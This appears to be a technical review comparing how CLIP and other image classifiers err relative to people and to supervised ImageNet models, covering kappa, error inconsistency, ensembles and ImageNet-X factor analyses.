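An ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 classes, so the researchers averaged its probabilities over all the classes in each category (every dog breed for "dog") and took the category with the highest average. This test is much coarser than ImageNet's own, because confusing two breeds of dog doesn't count as an error.

The models were:

- 24 supervised convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters (ResNet-50 is one)
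- the eight contrastive networks from the 2020 comparison
- five vision transformers with ImageNet labels
- six BiT models pretrained on the ImageNet collection of 14 million images
- two SWSL models, pretrained on 940 million social-media images
- five adversarially trained ResNet-50s, which learn to withstand small changes designed to mislead them
- Noisy Student, which learned partly from 300 million images with automatic labels
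- one CLIP model, the ViT-B/32, then the strongest that OpenAI had released.

On sketches, most of these models made highly consistent errors. This group included supervised, contrastive and adversarially trained networks as well as transformers, so neither the architecture nor the loss made much difference. The errors of CLIP and SWSL were less like the group's and more like people's. Geirhos and colleagues described some of the data-rich models as the first to share more errors with people than with standard models.

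SWSL falls outside the cluster even though it is an ordinary convolutional network, trained on hashtagged images with a classification loss and fine-tuned on ImageNet. A model can therefore fall outside the cluster without training on captions or using a contrastive loss, which suggests that the web images are a cause.

Over all 17 sets, the pattern is less tidy. The table gives each model's accuracy and its average kappa with the human observers.

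| Model | Training images | Accuracy, 17 sets (%) | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 70.8 | 0.281 |
| BiT, ResNet-101 | 14 million | 67.2 | 0.252 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (strongest version) | 1.3 million | 50.1 | 0.240 |
| SWSL, ResNeXt-101 | 940 million | 69.8 | 0.237 |
| SWSL, ResNet-50 | 940 million | 67.7 | 0.211 |
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9 | 0.208 |
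| SimCLR, ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 59.6 | 0.179 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9 | 0.169 |

*(The BiT model is the one of the six with the highest kappa.)*

CLIP has the highest kappa with people, but the number of training images doesn't predict the other models' kappas well. The SWSL version of ResNet-50 is 12 points more accurate than the plain version, yet their kappas are almost the same. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet and is the least accurate model in the table, but its kappa is slightly higher than that of the larger SWSL model.

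Geirhos and colleagues found that the average combines two patterns. On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images), a model's accuracy predicted its kappa with people almost perfectly, and models trained on large datasets scored higher on both. CLIP had the highest kappa on these sets, with the SWSL models close behind. On the other 12 sets, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors. Those sets included images with changed colours, low contrast, added noise or rotation, and photographs redrawn in the style of a painting.

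People were more accurate than the models on the five sets, but the better models were more accurate than people on the 12. These accuracy differences matter because of a property of kappa.

### The ceiling on kappa

Two classifiers with different accuracies cannot have a kappa of 1, because the more accurate one must be right on some images that the other gets wrong. The silhouettes from *Beyond accuracy* provide an example. According to Geirhos and colleagues, people recognized 75% of them and the convolutional networks 54% on average. If a person and a network with these accuracies erred independently, their expected agreement would be

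0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.46 = 0.52

Agreement is highest if the network is right only where the person is also right. Out of 100 silhouettes, both are then right on 54 and both wrong on 25, and the person alone is right on 21. The observed agreement is 0.79, which gives

kappa = (0.79 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.56

No network with 54% accuracy can have a higher kappa than this with that person. If the network were 95% accurate, the maximum kappa would be 0.27. If it were perfect, kappa would be zero, whichever images the person got wrong.

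Klein and colleagues showed that many of the model-human comparisons in the 2021 data involve large differences in accuracy, so kappa had to be low in those cases. They also extended their interpretation of kappa as a copying rate. Suppose a model copies a share c of a person's responses and otherwise answers independently. If the person's accuracy is p and the model's overall accuracy is q, then

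kappa = c × 2p(1 − p) / (1 − pq − (1 − p)(1 − q))

In the silhouette example, the fraction is 0.375 / 0.48 = 0.78. To reach the ceiling of 0.56, the network would have to copy 72% of the person's responses and get all the other silhouettes wrong. The match can therefore be closer than a kappa of 0.56 suggests.

The ceiling may partly explain why the five sets differ from the 12. Where people are more accurate than models, a better model comes closer to human accuracy, which raises its ceiling. Where models are already more accurate than people, further gains widen the gap and lower the ceiling. Part of the correlation on the five sets may therefore follow from the arithmetic, without any change in how the models recognize objects. The size of that part is unclear, because the models' actual kappas could be well below the ceiling.

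The same reasoning applies to comparisons between CLIP and a supervised ImageNet model. The best CLIP model has an accuracy of 60.2% on ImageNet-Sketch and ResNet-101 has 25.2%, so their kappa cannot be above 0.36, even if CLIP is right on every sketch that ResNet-101 recognizes. Two ordinary ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, had a kappa of 0.74 on the sketches of Geirhos and colleagues, though the figures are not directly comparable because those sketches have 16 categories instead of 1,000. Still, a model can leave the cluster by recognizing many sketches that the others miss, without failing on any that they get right.

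### How certain the rankings are

The 2021 rankings did not include confidence intervals. Klein and colleagues calculated them by bootstrapping. They drew trials at random from the recorded data, with replacement, until they had as many as in the original experiment, and then recalculated every model's score. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of each model's scores as its interval.

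CLIP still came first, but every model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking, so CLIP's lead of 0.029 over the best BiT model is uncertain. The order as a whole was fairly stable. Kendall's tau between the original and resampled rankings averaged 0.88, which means that about 94% of model pairs kept their order.

A supervised ResNet-50 is 18 places below CLIP (0.208 against 0.281), and the overlap between neighbouring models' intervals does not show whether that gap is reliable. Overlapping intervals are also a loose test because all the models classified the same images and were compared with the same human responses. A direct test of the difference between two models could detect gaps that the separate intervals do not reveal.

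People still shared more errors with each other than with any model. Some of this gap must arise because similar accuracies raise the ceiling on possible agreement, and two people usually have more similar accuracies than a person and a network, but Klein and colleagues considered the general conclusion sound.

They advise collecting at least 1,000 trials per classifier and aiming for accuracy of about 75%. In the 2021 data, the edge drawings and silhouettes had only 160 trials per observer, and the sketches had 800. The distorted photographs had more than 1,000 per observer, but the experiments split most of them among several distortion strengths, so kappa for each strength is computed from a few hundred images at most. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, even 400 trials gave an interval about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap between people and machines. Averaging over many conditions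 makes the overall scores more precise, but a model's kappa on a single type of distortion can be very uncertain.

### Why CLIP stood out

Geirhos and colleagues tested three explanations for CLIP's unusual results.

Training on a large dataset is not enough to make a model's errors human-like. Noisy Student was trained on 300 million images, compared with CLIP's 400 million, and was the most accurate of the 52 models on the altered images. Yet its kappa with people was only 0.169, below that of a plain ResNet-50. This comparison exaggerates how differently Noisy Student errs, because it was far more accurate than the human observers, which made its highest possible kappa lower than CLIP's. Geirhos and colleagues also noted that Noisy Student's extra images were labelled automatically, while CLIP's came with text from the web.

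In their regression on all 52 models, training on more data than standard ImageNet predicted a higher kappa with people (p < 0.001), and so did a transformer architecture (p = 0.02). Self-supervised training had no significant effect overall, but its effect depended on the size of the dataset. That dependence must come from CLIP alone, because all eight contrastive image-only networks were trained on ImageNet. The p-values also assume that the models are independent data points, which is doubtful because six are BiT models and five are adversarially trained versions of one network.

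About 6% of the labels on ImageNet's validation images are wrong, and a model that never trained on ImageNet's labels might have avoided learning from such mistakes. To test whether better labels would help, the researchers had CLIP relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet images and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the new labels. One version learned only CLIP's top choice for each image, and another learned its probabilities for all classes. Neither was noticeably more robust or more human-like than an ordinary ResNet-50.

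The second version reproduced CLIP's probabilities on ImageNet photographs almost exactly, yet it didn't behave like CLIP on altered images. This is good evidence that matching CLIP's answers on ImageNet photographs isn't enough to give a model CLIP's robustness.

The experiment is weaker as a test of better labels. The two new networks matched ImageNet's original validation labels on only 63.5% and 64.6% of images. Mistakes in ImageNet's labels could account for only a small part of this disagreement, so CLIP's labels were probably worse overall than the ones they replaced. The experiment also kept ImageNet's photographs, so it does not test what captions contribute when they accompany hundreds of millions of different pictures.

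OpenAI also trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, using the same loss and 400 million images. It did poorly on most of the 17 sets, but not on images filtered to leave only fine detail. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CLIP's loss is not enough by itself and interacts with the architecture. Their transformers trained on class labels didn't match CLIP's kappa either. The ViT-B pretrained on 14 million images reached 0.209.

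The ResNet-50 result also limits what CLIP's training data can explain, because this model was trained on the same web images as the transformer. But on the natural shifts that Crabbé and colleagues tested, OpenAI's ResNet-50 was clearly more accurate than a supervised one. The web images evidently helped with the drawings and unusual photographs in those tests, but helped less with artificial distortions such as noise, which may be rare on the web. Geirhos and colleagues thought that CLIP had probably been trained on many greyscale and low-contrast pictures but few images like their cue-conflict ones.

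None of the three tests trained a transformer on CLIP's images with class labels instead of captions. That experiment would have separated the effects of the captions and the loss from the effect of the images. Without it, the reason for CLIP's position remains unclear.

The group settled a similar question about SimCLR with a matched comparison. SimCLR had coped unusually well with noise and low contrast, but so did supervised networks trained on the same kinds of cropped and recoloured copies of images. The advantage therefore came from the copies rather than from SimCLR's contrastive loss, which had seemed a possible reason.

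### Shared data and shared shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues proposed that many different networks made the same errors because they learn the same shortcuts from the same data. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training images without capturing what defines the object, such as recognizing an elephant by the texture of its skin. If an easy shortcut works on ImageNet, any sufficiently flexible network will learn it, whatever its architecture, and will misclassify the images where the shortcut fails.

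Two predictions follow. The first is that two copies of the same architecture trained on different images should share fewer errors than two different architectures trained on the same images. The researchers tested this with Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which the style of a painting replaces each photograph's texture. The second is that a ResNet-50 should share more errors with another flexible network, such as a transformer, than with one too restricted to learn the same rules. They tested this with BagNet-9, which can only combine evidence from very small patches of an image.

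| Kappa of a standard ResNet-50 with | Sketches | Stylized images | Edge drawings | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same training images | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Second ResNet-50, stylized training images | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| ViT-S, a small transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

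Both predictions held on all five sets, although the difference was small for silhouettes in the first test and for cue-conflict images in the second. The Stylized-ImageNet result is more relevant here because the two ResNet-50s had the same classes and trained on images of the same objects, and only the appearance of those images differed. Their kappa on edge drawings was 0.10, compared with 0.68 for two different architectures.

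The ceiling on kappa weakens this evidence somewhat. A network trained on stylized images is probably much better at classifying them than a standard ResNet-50, and BagNet-9 is probably less accurate overall. Either difference in accuracy would lower kappa even if the networks relied on similar features. Geirhos and colleagues also acknowledged that their hypothesis might be wrong.

If this hypothesis is right, CLIP also relies on shortcuts but should fail on different images from supervised ImageNet models, because web pictures offer different shortcuts from ImageNet's photographs. The hypothesis also fits the sketch results, where SWSL and CLIP both fell outside the ImageNet cluster. It fits Noisy Student's low kappa less obviously, unless the ceiling or the choice of its 300 million images explains that result.

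### Later tests on the same images

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, ran newer models on the 17 sets. CLIP's larger ViT-L/14 had a kappa of 0.28 with people when it used 80 sentence templates per class. With a single template, its accuracy fell from 71% to 55%, but its kappa fell only to 0.26. The wording of the templates can therefore affect whether CLIP recognizes many of the altered images but have little effect on how human-like its errors are.

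ViT-22B, a very large transformer trained on 4 billion images, also had a kappa of 0.26, with an accuracy of 80%. Imagen, a model that generates pictures from text, had the highest kappa, 0.31. To use it as a classifier, the researchers added noise to a test image, had Imagen reconstruct the image once for each class name, and chose the class that gave the closest reconstruction. Imagen learned from text as CLIP did, but without CLIP's contrastive loss, so that loss is not necessary for a kappa at CLIP's level. These values are close together and were reported without confidence intervals, so their order is uncertain. All of them were well below the agreement between people.

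The strength of a distortion affects the ranking too. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the human responses from 2021 and objected to averages that mix easy and nearly unrecognizable images. They measured each condition (one type of distortion at one strength) by its effect on people:

difficulty score = (mean logit accuracy on the distorted images − mean logit accuracy on undistorted images) / standard deviation on undistorted images

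A more negative score means the distortion made recognition harder. A clustering method then sorted the conditions into four groups: a reference group where distortion had little or no effect, near shifts, far shifts, and extreme shifts on which people were guessing. Xu and colleagues ranked 31 models only on the near and far shifts.

They also averaged kappa with misclassification agreement, which measures how often the model and the person chose the same wrong category on images both got wrong, corrected for chance. This would distinguish a model that wrongly answers "knife" from one that wrongly answers "clock" on the same image. They then divided the average by the same measure for pairs of people.

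| Type of shift | More human-like errors | Less human-like errors |
|---|---|---|
| Near | vision-language models, convolutional networks | vision transformers |
| Far | vision-language models, vision transformers | convolutional networks |

The vision-language models were mainly versions of CLIP, with either a transformer or a ResNet as the image encoder. As a group, they did well on both near and far shifts, but the ResNet versions were more human-like on near shifts than on far ones, much like ordinary convolutional networks. On far shifts, kappa between convolutional networks and people dropped almost to zero for blurred and noisy images. CLIP's training evidently did not remove the weaknesses of its image encoder. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues had also obtained poor results from the CLIP model with a ResNet-50.

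The vision transformers made the least human-like errors on near shifts, although they were often at least as accurate as the other models. On both types of shift, no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

The reanalysis used the same human data as the earlier work, with about four observers per condition, so it does not independently confirm the earlier results. It included sketches and blurred images but left out silhouettes, edge drawings and cue-conflict images, which are three of the five sets on which accuracy had predicted human-like errors. The significance tests count different sizes of the same network as separate models, and the transformer group includes EfficientNet, a convolutional network.

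Xu and colleagues' choice of models is the main weakness in their study as a comparison between CLIP and supervised ImageNet models. In the two image-only groups, all the convolutional networks and most of the transformers were trained on ImageNet, while the vision-language models were trained on far larger collections of captioned web images. Xu and colleagues suggest that language may guide a model towards human-like confusions, but their comparison cannot separate an effect of language from an effect of the training images.

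## Whether errors diverge as training methods diverge

Before CLIP, classifiers that did well on ImageNet made largely the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in all 2,145 pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the test photographs, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent (a kappa of about 0.6). All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the photographs, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

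In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), Mania and Sra used the same 66 models to measure the share of all photographs on which the less accurate model of a pair is right and the more accurate one is wrong. They called this share the dominance probability. It was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs, and it shrank as the gap in accuracy widened. A better ImageNet model was therefore right on nearly everything that a weaker one got right, and on some more photographs besides. The dominance probability is tied to error inconsistency (d), the share of photographs that exactly one model gets right:

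d = difference in accuracy + 2 × dominance probability

This similarity might only reflect a lack of variety among the models, since nearly all of the most accurate ones were trained with supervision on ImageNet or similar data. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues raised this possibility in 2021 and tested it with models trained in very different ways, including CLIP.

### One ResNet-50 and fifty partners

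They trained or collected 82 models and compared the others with one fixed ResNet-50, sorting the partners into five groups by how their training differed from that of the ResNet-50:

- random restart: the same network and settings, with different random starting weights
- hyperparameters: a ResNet with other settings, such as the learning rate
- architecture: another kind of network, with supervised training on ImageNet
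- training objective: SimCLR, and a small transformer that learned partly by imitating another network
- dataset: models trained on larger collections, including CLIP and ALIGN, a CLIP-type model that Chao Jia and colleagues trained on a separate collection of images with noisy web text.

The main comparison uses only the 50 partners with ImageNet accuracy between 74% and 78%. Without this limit, d would partly measure the partner's accuracy. For example, MPL, with 90.2% accuracy, has a d of 17.4% with the ResNet-50, but 13.7 points of that are the difference in accuracy. The ResNet-50 is right where MPL is wrong on fewer than 2% of photographs. Among the 50 partners, the difference in accuracy accounts for at most about 2.4 points of d.

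| Difference from the ResNet-50 | Partners | Error inconsistency d (%) | Mean d (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random restart | 1 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0.76 |
| Hyperparameters | 26 | 8.5–11.3 | 9.5 | 0.70–0.77 |
| Architecture | 17 | 10.3–14.7 | 11.7 | 0.60–0.71 |
| Training objective | 2 | 12.5–12.8 | 12.6 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Dataset | 4 | 12.5–23.0 | 18.4 | 0.37–0.65 |

*(The means and kappas are calculations from the published accuracies and values of d, with the ResNet-50 at 76.5%.)*

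The average rises at every step, but the groups overlap. ViT-B/16, a transformer trained on ImageNet alone, has the largest value in the architecture group, and its 14.7% is higher than either value in the objective group. With 50,000 test photographs, the sampling error in each d is below half a percentage point, so the differences between individual partners are mostly real. The order of the groups is less certain, because one group has a single partner and another has two.

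The errors of the most differently trained pairs are clearly correlated, though less so than those of two ImageNet networks. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues describe them as "uncorrelated", which is too strong. Two models with about 76% accuracy and independent errors would have a d of about 36%. The highest d in the table is 23.0%, for zero-shot ALIGN, which gives a kappa of 0.37. Zero-shot CLIP has a d of 21.4% and a kappa of 0.40.

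The study's kappa values also fit the reports that most models share errors. Models trained on ImageNet's photographs with different objectives have a kappa of about 0.65, within the range for a change of architecture, much as Geirhos and colleagues had found with drawings and silhouettes. Only the three models trained on captioned web images fall below that range. According to the earlier estimate from Meding and colleagues' data, two ImageNet models could have a kappa of around 0.5 just because they find the same images difficult. Values of 0.37 and 0.40 therefore suggest that the zero-shot models recognize some photographs that ImageNet models generally miss, or miss some that those models find easy.

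The dominance probabilities suggest the same. Zero-shot ALIGN is slightly less accurate than the ResNet-50, but on 11.0% of all photographs it is right and the ResNet-50 is wrong. For the ResNet-50 and zero-shot CLIP, the figure is 10.7%. Both exceed the 9% maximum that Mania and Sra found among 66 ImageNet models.

### What averaging two models reveals

If two models make mistakes on different photographs, combining them should give a better classifier. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested this by building ensembles that average two models' scores for each class and choose the class with the highest average. They first calibrated each model by dividing its scores by a constant, chosen so that its confidence matched how often it was right, because an overconfident model would otherwise determine the ensemble's choice too often.

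The ResNet-50 (76.5%) and zero-shot ALIGN (75.5%) reached 83.4% together. With a restarted copy of itself as partner, the ResNet-50 reached only 77.3%.

The result for ALIGN sets a lower limit on how much the errors must differ, without any need to look at individual photographs. At least one of the two models is right on

(76.5% + 75.5% + d) / 2 = 76% + d/2

of the photographs. To reach 83.4%, d must therefore be at least 14.8%, unless averaging also corrects photographs that both models got wrong. This can happen. If one model ranks "wolf" first and "husky" second, and the other ranks "malamute" first and "husky" second, the average may put "husky" on top.

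Averaging two models rarely gives the right answer for a photograph that both got wrong, but it does so more often as their training differs more. It succeeded on 94 of 7,154 such photographs (1.3%) when the partner was a restarted network, 190 of 6,246 (3.0%) when the partner had a different architecture, and 355 of 5,192 (6.8%) when the partner came from the dataset group. If the 6.8% rate also holds for ALIGN, the minimum d falls to about 12%. That is still above the 8.5% between the ResNet-50 and its restarted copy, and well below the measured value of 23.0%.

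The size of the gain is a less direct measure of how much errors differ, because it also depends on which model prevails when only one is right. If c is the share of those photographs that the ensemble gets right, with the few rescues counted in, then

ensemble accuracy = average accuracy + (c − ½) × d

Choosing between the two answers at random (c = 50%) would produce no gain, however large d was. The published accuracies imply that c is about 61% for the restarted network and 82% for ALIGN. With a c of 61%, ALIGN would have added only 2.6 points to the average accuracy instead of 7.4. Most of ALIGN's advantage over the restarted network therefore depends on the right model being the more confident one more often.

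Combining a model with a much weaker one can still improve accuracy. A smaller CLIP model with a zero-shot accuracy of 63.3% raised the ResNet-50's accuracy by more than a percentage point. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues started with a BiT model at 82.9% accuracy and reached 86.7% by adding only models below 77.5%. If the better models were right on every image that the weaker ones got right, adding the weaker ones could have helped only by reducing noise.

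### Human-made objects and natural classes

A model's relative confidence also indicates what kinds of image it handles well. If each photograph is plotted by the ResNet-50's confidence and its partner's, those on which both models are equally confident fall on the diagonal. The angle from the diagonal measures how much more confident one model is than the other. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues computed this angle for three partners: a restarted ResNet-50, an EfficientNet (another supervised convolutional network) and the smaller CLIP model.

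Neither the ResNet-50 nor the restarted network was noticeably more confident than the other on the photographs that it alone got right. CLIP was much more confident than the ResNet-50 on photographs that only CLIP got right, and the ResNet-50 was much more confident on those that only it got right. The EfficientNet's differences from the ResNet-50 were larger than the restarted network's but smaller than CLIP's.

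They then arranged the same photographs by ImageNet class. ImageNet generally gives related classes nearby numbers, with natural classes, mostly animals, at the low numbers and human-made objects at higher ones. CLIP was stronger on the human-made objects (roughly classes 500 to 900), and the ResNet-50 was stronger on the natural classes (0 to 300). The EfficientNet's strengths and weaknesses did not follow this grouping.

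The CLIP model in this comparison used a linear classifier fitted to ImageNet's labels instead of zero-shot classification, so confusing class names or badly worded templates cannot explain the split. The loss is also an unlikely cause, because the split reappeared when SimCLR, which also has a contrastive loss, replaced the ResNet-50. CLIP was again stronger on human-made objects. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspected that the split came from how CLIP's images were collected, and one candidate is how often each class appears on the web. They did not test this, and CLIP differs from SimCLR in its captions and other details as well as in its images.

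The split between natural and human-made classes is also only a tendency. Giving the ResNet-50 more weight on natural classes and CLIP more weight on human-made ones raised the ensemble's accuracy from 80.42% to 80.45%, a gain of fewer than 15 photographs. Knowing whether a class is natural or human-made adds almost no information beyond the two models' confidences.

### Data, loss and zero-shot testing

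The "dataset" group varies more than the training data. Of its four partners within the accuracy band, the three trained on web images also learned from captions with a contrastive loss, and the two with the highest d were those tested zero-shot. The fourth, ViT-S/16, was pretrained with class labels on the larger ImageNet collection of 14 million images. Its d is 12.5%, no higher than that of several networks trained only on the standard ImageNet, so more photographs from the same source made little difference.

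The best-controlled comparison in the study is between SimCLR and the smaller CLIP model with its fitted classifier. Both were trained with a contrastive loss, use a classifier fitted on ImageNet's labels, and are about 76% accurate. SimCLR's d with the ResNet-50 is 12.8% and CLIP's is 16.9%. Accuracy, zero-shot testing and the contrastive loss therefore cannot explain the four-point difference. The web images, the captions and the architecture remain possible causes. The architecture may account for some of it, because ViT-B/16 reached 14.7% without any web data.

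Zero-shot testing accounts for much of the rest. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues list several web-trained models twice, once zero-shot and once with a classifier fitted to ImageNet's labels. Some of these entries fall outside the accuracy band, so it helps to split d into the photographs only the ResNet-50 gets right and those only its partner gets right.

| Partner | Accuracy (%) | d (%) | Only ResNet-50 right (%) | Only partner right (%) | Kappa |
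|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller CLIP, zero-shot | 63.3 | 26.8 | 20.0 | 6.8 | 0.38 |
| Smaller CLIP, linear classifier | 75.7 | 16.9 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 0.54 |
| Larger CLIP, zero-shot | 76.6 | 21.4 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 0.40 |
| Larger CLIP, linear classifier | 85.0 | 16.4 | 3.9 | 12.5 | 0.48 |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | 75.5 | 23.0 | 12.0 | 11.0 | 0.37 |
| ALIGN, linear classifier | 84.7 | 16.8 | 4.3 | 12.5 | 0.47 |
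| BiT, JFT classes mapped to ImageNet's | 65.6 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 8.3 | 0.34 |
| BiT, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 82.9 | 15.9 | 4.8 | 11.1 | 0.51 |

*(The last three columns are calculations from the published accuracies and values of d.)*

When the web-trained model is given a classifier fitted to ImageNet's labels, the share of photographs that only the ResNet-50 gets right falls by more than half in every case, and the share that only the web-trained model gets right rises slightly. Most of the errors that a zero-shot model makes and the ResNet-50 avoids therefore come from matching image features to class names, or from habits of ImageNet's labellers that the zero-shot model has had no chance to learn, rather than from features missing in its image encoder. The photographs that only the web-trained model gets right are better evidence that the features themselves differ.

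This also shows a weakness in matching models by accuracy. The larger CLIP model is 76.6% accurate zero-shot, but a classifier fitted to its encoder's features reaches 85.0%. It falls into the same accuracy band as the ResNet-50 because its stronger encoder makes up for a less well-fitted final step. These two models will disagree more than two that reach 76% by similar means.

BiT complicates any explanation based on captions, because it learned from JFT-300M's class labels instead. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues translated BiT's original JFT classes into ImageNet's, its kappa with the ResNet-50 was 0.34, slightly below that of any zero-shot model. Like zero-shot CLIP and ALIGN, this version of BiT was pretrained on hundreds of millions of images from outside ImageNet and was not trained on ImageNet's labels. Some of its errors must come from imperfect translation between the two lists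 of classes, so its training images alone cannot explain the low kappa.

The ensemble results also hint that web-trained models share errors with each other, whatever loss they were trained with. Adding zero-shot ALIGN raised an EfficientNet's accuracy from 80.9% to 84.9%, but raised the fine-tuned BiT model's only from 82.9% to 83.2%. BiT would gain less if it was already right on many of the images where ALIGN could have helped. However, this is a single pair, and BiT's small gain is hard to reconcile with the 86.7% the ensemble reached after more weak models were added. A d between two web-trained models would settle the question, but the study measures every d it lists against the same ResNet-50.

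The models' features provide some evidence that does not depend on zero-shot testing. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues joined part of the ResNet-50's feature vector to part of another model's, keeping the combined vector no longer than the original, and fitted a linear classifier. Half-and-half mixtures did better than either model's full vector, and the mixture with CLIP did best. Each model's features therefore contain information about ImageNet's classes that the other's lack. When they selected the most diverse features first, a mixture with CLIP reached 76% with 512 features, compared with 2,304 for a mixture with a restarted network. This difference may partly reflect how compact CLIP's features are, since they reach 75.7% on their own.

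### Later comparisons

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, calculated dominance probabilities for a large set of ImageNet models, two versions of CLIP and two of BiT. Zero-shot CLIP had the highest values, along with a BiT model whose fine-tuning they had stopped early, when its effective robustness was greatest. Here too, a model trained on class labels but not yet fully fitted to ImageNet stood out alongside CLIP.

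Models also differ in their errors without web training. *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* (Roth, Thede and colleagues, 2023) applied the method of the 82-model study to 466 pairs drawn from 301 ImageNet models. Even a model about 20 points less accurate than its partner was the only one of the two to classify around 2% of all photographs correctly. The share was about 0.03% for a ResNet-50 with random weights, so luck does not explain this result. It was 6.8% for the smaller CLIP model, which was 13 points less accurate than the trained ResNet-50 when tested zero-shot.

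Roth and colleagues also found that these photographs cluster in related classes, especially when the weaker model is the one that classifies them correctly. A model can therefore have its own strengths without training on web images. This makes the split between natural and human-made classes somewhat less surprising, but it does not explain why CLIP's strengths are in human-made objects.

No published study appears to have repeated the 82-model design with the web-trained models of 2025 and 2026. Zero-shot models also now exceed the design's accuracy range. The DataComp model that Crabbé and colleagues tested in 2023 already scored 79%. A repeat would need a stronger supervised network as the fixed model for comparison.

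The closest recent studies either omit supervised ImageNet models or address a different question. *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Across all 136 pairs of models, the correlation in which questions both models answered correctly averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. The errors of web-trained models thus depend on who built them, but the correlation is substantial even between families. These correlations are calculated over questions, so they cannot be compared directly with kappas for ImageNet photographs.

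*G2D* (2026) pairs CLIP with Qwen3-VL-8B, a generative vision-language model, on eight image collections that include ImageNet. It measures how complementary two models are by taking the images that at least one gets wrong and computing the share that the other gets right. By this measure, the ResNet-50 and its restarted copy would score about 30%, and the ResNet-50 and zero-shot ALIGN about 65%. *G2D* reports that the generative model's advantage is greatest on the images where CLIP is least confident, so confidence is again a useful guide to which of two models to trust.

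*COOkeD* (2025) combines an ordinary classifier with CLIP, but its purpose is to detect images outside the known classes. *LAION-C* (2025) compares web-scale models only with people, reporting kappa values between 0.15 and 0.45. So it is an open question whether current web-trained models still differ from supervised ImageNet models as much as CLIP and ALIGN did in 2021.

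## Mistakes sorted by texture, occlusion, pose and other factors

Kappa and error inconsistency measure how many photographs two models disagree on, but not what those photographs have in common. If CLIP-type models do well on odd textures and supervised ImageNet models do well on odd poses, a user could anticipate how their errors differ. Testing for such a pattern requires a record of what is unusual about each photograph.

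### Sixteen ways for a photograph to be unusual

*ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) labels all 50,000 of ImageNet's validation photographs and 12,000 of its training photographs for factors such as texture, occlusion and pose. A trained annotator saw each photograph next to three typical examples of its class and ticked every way in which it differed from them.

| Factor | Difference from the typical examples | Validation images |
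|---|---|---|
| Pose | different pose or position in the frame | 39,862 |
| Background | different background | 35,467 |
| Pattern | different pattern, such as stripes | 15,401 |
| Color | different colour | 12,995 |
| Subcategory | distinct type or breed within the class | 3,606 |
| Smaller | object fills little of the scene | 2,866 |
| Shape | different shape | 1,889 |
| Multiple objects | another prominent object present | 1,837 |
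| Partial view | edge of the frame cuts off the object | 1,504 |
| Texture | different texture, such as a shorn sheep | 878 |
| Style | different image style, such as a sketch | 574 |
| Darker | darker lighting | 515 |
| Larger | object dominates the image | 390 |
| Object blocking | another object covers part of it | 219 |
| Person blocking | a person covers part of it | 105 |
| Brighter | brighter lighting | 95 |

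The typical examples were the three photographs per class that a ResNet-50 classified correctly with the highest confidence. "Unusual" therefore means unlike the photographs that were easiest for one supervised ImageNet model, so a comparison might be biased against such models. The bias is probably much weaker than in ImageNet-A, because people chose the factors, and the set still includes photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly.

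Idrissi and colleagues examined about 2,200 models and found that most had trouble with the same factors, including subcategory, texture, occlusion by other objects, and shape. A model's overall accuracy predicted its accuracy on each factor well. Self-supervised models differed only slightly from supervised ones, which is consistent with the small effect SimCLR's loss had in the kappa comparisons.

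### The error ratio

Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, used the annotations to compare two vision transformers (ViT-B/16) and two ConvNeXts, a modern kind of convolutional network, all of similar size. One model of each architecture is supervised, trained on the labels of the larger ImageNet collection and then on those of the standard one. The other is a CLIP-type model trained on LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned web images. Both supervised models score 85.5% on ImageNet. The CLIP-type models score 67.0% (ViT) and 66.3% (ConvNeXt) zero-shot.

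For each factor, Vishniakov and colleagues calculated

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with the factor) / (1 − accuracy on all images)

A ratio of 2 for texture means that the model is wrong twice as often on photographs with an unusual texture as on photographs in general. The CLIP-type models had lower ratios than the supervised ones, most clearly for shape, subcategory, texture, object blocking and darker images. All four models had high ratios for smaller objects, object blocking, person blocking, shape, subcategory and texture, and texture had the highest ratio for each model. Vishniakov and colleagues concluded that CLIP models make fewer mistakes relative to their ImageNet accuracy, and thought that more diverse training data was the main reason.

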